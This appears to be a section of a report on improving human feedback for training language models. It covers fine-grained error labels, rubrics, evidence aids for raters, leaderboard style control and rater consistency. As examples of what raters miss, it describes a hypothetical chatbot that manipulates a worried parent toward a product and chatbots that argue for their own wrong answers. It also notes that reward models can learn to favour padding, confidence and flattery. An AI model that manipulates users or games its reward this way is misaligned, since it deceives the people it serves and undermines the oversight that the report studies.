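Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowd workers mark errors in answers from a small language model. The workers judged the answers' faithfulness to relevant source passages they were given. They highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. Workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error.

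The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of fault. The factual model used the source passages to score each sentence, giving +1 if it detected no error and −1 if it detected one. Its scores matched the workers' labels 77.8% of the time. The completeness model was 70.9% accurate at predicting which of two answers left out less, whereas a reward model trained on overall preferences was 57.2% accurate at predicting those preferences.

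Workers found fewer factual errors and more complete answers after training with the three models than after training on overall preferences when they looked for particular faults. When they compared whole answers, they preferred those from training with the three models in 30.5% of 200 comparisons and those from training on overall preferences in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance, so the improvement hardly showed in their overall judgments.

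Rewarding each accurate sentence encourages padding, because eight accurate sentences earn more than two, even when two would answer the question. The relevance reward counteracted this. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers grew by about three quarters because the model copied long passages from the source. When they removed the factual reward instead, the model gave short answers and made things up.

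In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the parts of an answer they liked and disliked, and to say why. The model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and the researchers trained it on pairs of successive versions. This worked better than training on ordinary comparisons of two answers, because successive versions differ in one passage and so give the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn from. But the marks record what annotators like, so an annotator who doesn't know that "forty minutes" is wrong may mark it as a strength.

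### Smaller questions about a whole conversation

A developer can also leave the text whole and ask raters a narrower question. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Raters judged conversations against 23 rules, one at a time. The rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice".

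Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against specific rules about harm and against one general rule, which forbade statements "that could be considered harmful". They combined the specific judgements into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for the combined verdict and 0.37 for the general rule. As with Dai's separate questions, agreement may have been higher only because raters knew which standard to apply.

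Yes-or-no checklists, or rubrics, work in a similar way. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether a response showed a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. They agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and an LLM judge agreed with them almost as often (86.7%, kappa 0.71).

Partly met items are harder to judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges agreed with experts in 89–98% of cases where the experts said that a research plan failed to meet an item. They agreed less often when the experts said that the plan met the item, probably because the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether using a rubric helps raters find more faults.

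### Evidence helps, but arguments can mislead

Sparrow also displayed excerpts from web pages beside its answers. Raters found its answers plausible and supported by the excerpts 78% of the time. But raters saw only evidence that Sparrow had found, and Glaese and colleagues warn that answers supported this way aren't necessarily true. Sparrow could often find convincing pages to support medical advice or even stereotypes.

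*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of help for raters. Google DeepMind had people from Prolific check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Participants, who could search the web, matched these labels 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI fact-checker matched them 87.7% of the time.

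The fact-checking program ran up to 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. For the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the program was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of participants 71.3%. Using the participants' majority verdicts for those sentences and the program's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

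Jain and colleagues then showed raters ten different selections of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped raters when the fact-checker was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters' only help was evidence. If the same 280 sentences went to raters, this implies that they judged about 85% of them correctly. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

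In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted plausible errors, making 30% of the details wrong on average. One group had the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and another an explanation by a language model.

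Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. Participants with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, but participants with the explanations missed more errors. The researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to the wrong ones. So participants who saw a wrong answer were often reading an argument for it, as users do when a chatbot defends its own mistake.

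An argument against an answer can also mislead raters. In Subbiah's study, GPT-4's lists of possible errors helped freelancers catch real errors in summaries, but at least once led them to accept a false objection. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study were better at resisting bad suggestions, perhaps because they could judge each marked phrase just by reading it.

### What the extra detail costs

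| Task | Time or pay |
|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one answer (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes, $1.65 |
| Compare four answers to one question (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes, $1.65 |
| Compare two answers claim by claim (Shi and colleagues) | 18 seconds more than an ordinary comparison |
| Research the accuracy of one sentence (Jain and colleagues) | About 2.4 minutes per rating |

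Wu and colleagues say that error marking costs no more than collecting preferences, which is true per question. But for the same money, a developer gets either error marks on one answer or six pairwise preferences among four answers.

Checking facts takes far more time. Each sentence in the study by Jain and colleagues received 5.5 ratings on average, or about 13 minutes of work. At that rate, checking a ten-sentence answer would take more than two hours of work.

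Sending people only the sentences the fact-checker is unsure about would cut this work by 85%. But nobody would then check the other 1,638 sentences, and by the study's figures the fact-checker was wrong about roughly 125 of those, more than the 111 or so it got wrong among the uncertain ones.

### When every claim is true

Suppose a parent asks whether Brookfield is a good school, and a chatbot replies: "Brookfield's maths pass rate has risen three years in a row, from 75% to 92%. Parents rate the school 4.6 out of 5." Raters check the claims against official records and find them all correct, so the answer scores 100%.

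The records also show that every pupil used to take the exam, but the school now enters only the strongest 70%. The share of all pupils who pass has therefore fallen from 75% to 64% (0.92 × 0.7). The answer suggests that maths teaching has improved, but the school may just have stopped entering pupils who would have failed.

Adding evidence for each claim wouldn't reveal that the apparent improvement is really a decline, because the passage about the pass rate confirms the pass rate. A search for passages that resemble the answer could easily miss the one about who took the exam. Raters would do better with a list of the main findings in the records, like the one for framing raters in the Somnel form. They would still have to connect two facts to see the decline, which they can't do while judging one claim at a time.

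The order of true claims can mislead too. "The company recalled the heater. Two customers died in fires" suggests that the deaths came after the recall, which is misleading if they came first and prompted it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) proposes an automatic method that checks individual facts and then the order of events. The method would catch the misplaced recall but not the missing information about the exam. One participant in the study by Shi and colleagues warned that analysing claims can mislead a rater who doesn't also read the whole text.

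Manipulation can be spread over a whole conversation. For example, a chatbot might ask how a user slept, then how their tiredness affects their children. Several messages later, it might recommend Somnel and, when the user hesitates, bring up the children again. A doctor might reasonably ask either of the opening questions, so a rater who saw each message separately could pass them all.

For manipulation, it therefore makes more sense to narrow the question, as DeepMind did with Sparrow, than to split up the text. A rater could read the whole conversation and answer, "After the user hesitated, did the chatbot return to a personal worry instead of giving new information?" But a list of such questions covers only the tactics its writers thought of. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke harmful behaviour of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of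 Sparrow's specific rules covered. A developer who uses narrow questions should therefore also ask raters whether anything else in the conversation seemed wrong.

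## Can the confounding be removed after the ratings are collected?

Checking claims one at a time is expensive, and developers already have millions of overall preference ratings from people who didn't check claims this way. Developers can try to correct these ratings by adjusting for visible cues, accounting for raters' weaknesses, or changing what the reward model learns.

### Holding length and formatting fixed

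When the Bradley-Terry formula ranks whole models, it explains each vote by the strengths of the two models alone. An extended version adds visible differences between their answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers in one cue, such as length, and each γ is the weight of that cue. An analyst estimates the strengths and weights together, then ranks the models by strength alone. The ranking shows which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting.

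Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 votes. In 800 of them A's answer is one unit longer, and A wins 60%. In the other 200 the answers are equally long, and A wins 45%. A wins 57% overall and ranks first. With length held fixed, B ranks first, because β_A − β_B is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. When A's answer is one unit longer, this difference plus the length effect γ must equal 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% win, so γ is 0.61.

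LMSYS, the research group behind the voting website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), applied this correction to the site's votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). The four cues were answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divided the difference between two answers on each cue by their combined total, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

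Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three cues had more than 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one unit longer than that of an equally strong rival wins 56% of the time. These are some of the changes in rank, with ties allowed:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
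| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The results depend on which cues the analyst includes. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but only 0.031 once it added length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the first weight on lists had included part of the effect of length. The weight on length may in turn include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure, such as completeness.

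For example, suppose that ratings follow this equation, with completeness and length in standard deviations:

rating = 0.6 × completeness + 0.2 × length + error

If completeness rises by 0.5 for each unit of length, a regression that leaves out completeness gives length a weight of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5. Adjusting for length then subtracts 0.5 points from an answer for each extra unit of length, although only 0.2 of those points were undeserved. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

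Correcting for an answer's position on the screen is safer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began adjusting some votes for raters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. If the site assigns models to sides at random, the left-hand answer is no better on average, so the adjustment removes no information about quality. Arena also added a correction for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

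### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the version without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A style weight estimated on one kind of request may therefore be wrong for another.

Other corrections cover more cues. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time may still be related to quality, since a model that reasons for longer may be both slower and more accurate. Arena has tested controls for emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, warn that better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.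 Sentiment is also a poor measure of flattery, because "You were right to shout at him" and "The trial went well" are both positive, but only the first is flattering. None of these controls measures how confident an answer sounds.

Small corrections can matter because the leading models' scores are close. On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 422 models on about 9.2 million votes, and only 35 points separated the first from the fifteenth. If the scores work like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the first model would beat the fifteenth in 55% of votes. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate, one standard deviation of extra length gave a slightly bigger advantage than that. Length may influence voters less now, but if its effect is still as large, controlling for it could reorder the top 15. In an earlier copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a preview of xAI's Grok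 3 was joint first without style control and third with it.

A developer can also add a length term while training a reward model and drop it when scoring answers. This is less reliable than on a leaderboard, where each model's strength is a single number that can't vary from answer to answer. A reward model computes its main score from the whole text, so it can learn to give long answers higher main scores even with a separate length term. The developer would also have to penalise any correlation between the main score and length.

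### Allowing for what raters can judge

*Does style matter?* corrects for cues without asking why raters rely on them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what they really value. A simple adjustment of this kind, though not necessarily the paper's own, multiplies the difference in scores by a number k:

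P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater's k for a pair ranges from 0 if they can only guess to 1 if they can judge it. Suppose the accurate answer deserves a score 2 points higher than the other. A rater with a k of 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with a k of 0.2 picks it 60%. An ordinary reward model trained on the second rater's choices would score the answers only 0.4 points apart. A developer who knows k can divide 0.4 by 0.2 to recover the 2 points.

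The researchers tested their method in a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable. The resulting preference models weighted factuality and other important characteristics more heavily than models from existing methods. This is an improvement, but giving factuality more weight helps only if the model can also identify which answers are factual.

The simple version also assumes that weak raters choose at random. If 60% of them prefer the answer that wrongly gives Somnel's gain as forty minutes, dividing by 0.2 turns a 0.4-point advantage for the false answer into a 2-point one. Averaging can't remove this error either, because the raters share it.

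To correct a shared error, a developer needs to know what raters believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes using evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback. A rater who thinks that Somnel saves forty minutes may choose the answer that says so because they value a large benefit. A developer who knows about this belief can infer that the rater might have chosen differently after reading the trial report. But a rater who knows the figure is wrong and doesn't care could make the same choice. The paper gives a theoretical account of when this ambiguity remains, and suggests a way to rely less on an exact model of each person's beliefs.

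### Does consistency imply validity?

Measuring how well raters judge usually requires questions with known answers. Checking whether a rater gives similar scores to the same or nearly the same item is easier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one PRISM participant rated an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

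They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. The researchers could not use people's backgrounds, politics or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen such raters out in advance.

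The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the labels depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, but without an independent judgement of harm, nobody can tell whether the new labels are better. Even removing raters at random would change some close votes. If 11 raters split 6 to 5 and a developer removes four at random, the majority changes 35% of the time. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the rating scale, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent.

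A rater can also be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check while judging a quality the developer didn't intend to measure. A rater who believes the popular myth about the Great Wall of China will also pass.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can even make confounding worse. Suppose half the raters always choose the longer answer, while the other half try to judge the facts and pick the more accurate answer 70% of the time. If they see the same pair twice, the raters who go by length always repeat their choice, but those who judge the facts repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A filter that removed the less consistent half would therefore leave only the raters who go by length.

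Consistency checks are still useful for finding people who click at random. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considered their votes arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

### Separate scores and editable preferences

Another approach is to train separate reward models for separate properties, as Dai's and Wu's teams did, so that a developer can decide how much each property counts. But if a confident tone affects the accuracy labels, the accuracy model will learn to reward confidence.

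Simple arithmetic on the scores doesn't remove the confounding. In the earlier example, each rating, one for accuracy and one for balance, had a weight of 0.6 on its own property and 0.6 on a shared general impression. Subtracting the balance rating from the accuracy rating cancels the impression, but the result correlates at 0.53 with accuracy and −0.53 with balance. A model trained on it would learn to give slanted answers as strongly as accurate ones.

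*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct what a preference model infers about them. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth in films. The preference model then learns only from these dimensions. After each choice, the person sees what the model inferred, for example that they love emotional films, and can remove or change it.

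The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The model predicted people's other choices better when limited to the named dimensions than when limited to random ones, and people's edits could improve the predictions further. The experiments with people didn't include chatbot answers. When the researchers applied the method to chatbot answers, the named dimensions captured 6% of the variation, compared with about 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the rest may be differences in topic that don't affect preferences, but it could also include a bias that none of the named dimensions covers.

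Predicting people's choices is also the wrong goal when those choices are biased. If someone tends to believe confident answers, a model that doesn't favour confidence should predict their choices less well, even if it ranks accurate answers higher. People also have to recognise a bias before they can remove it. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment didn't realise that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his accent.

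A developer could instead edit written principles like those that Findeis and colleagues extract from preference data. In one test, they reversed all the labels in a dataset and extracted principles from 324 of the comparisons. An LLM judge that followed these principles matched 61% of the reversed labels on other comparisons, against 34% without them. Written principles can therefore override a judge's usual preferences. But a judge without a relevant principle still applies those preferences, so deleting "choose the longer answer" may not remove a bias toward length. The developer might have to write "ignore length" and test whether length still affects the judge's choices.

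### Testing a correction

A developer can't judge a correction by whether the same raters approve of the result, because if they like padding or flattery, removing it should lower their approval. Showing that answers have become shorter or less flattering isn't enough either.

Suppose raters always choose the longer of two answers. In 60 of 100 pairs the longer answer is better because it is more complete, and in the other 40 it is worse because it is padded. The raters are right 60% of the time. If a correction removes length as a signal and leaves the reward model no other information, the model chooses at random and is right 50% of the time.

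To do better, the developer needs people with the source material to check at least a sample of the answers. They can then test the corrected reward model separately on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse. A good correction improves the model's choices when the longer answer is worse, without making them much worse when it is better. The same test works for confidence, with confident answers that are right or wrong, and for flattery, with users who are right or wrong. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which would show how these cues affect votes. The trials would still need an independent measure of quality to show whether a correction removes too much.

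Manipulation is harder to correct because raters may not notice it. If 100 raters all approve of a manipulative answer, reweighting their ratings won't change the result. If three object, a developer could give those three more weight, but would need a reason to trust them, such as good results on planted examples. In Sabour's financial scenarios, only a few users of the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but none of the neutral assistant's users did, so a developer could have learned something from those few comments. When nobody objects, the evidence has to come from outside the ratings, such as from the instructions the company gave its chatbot.
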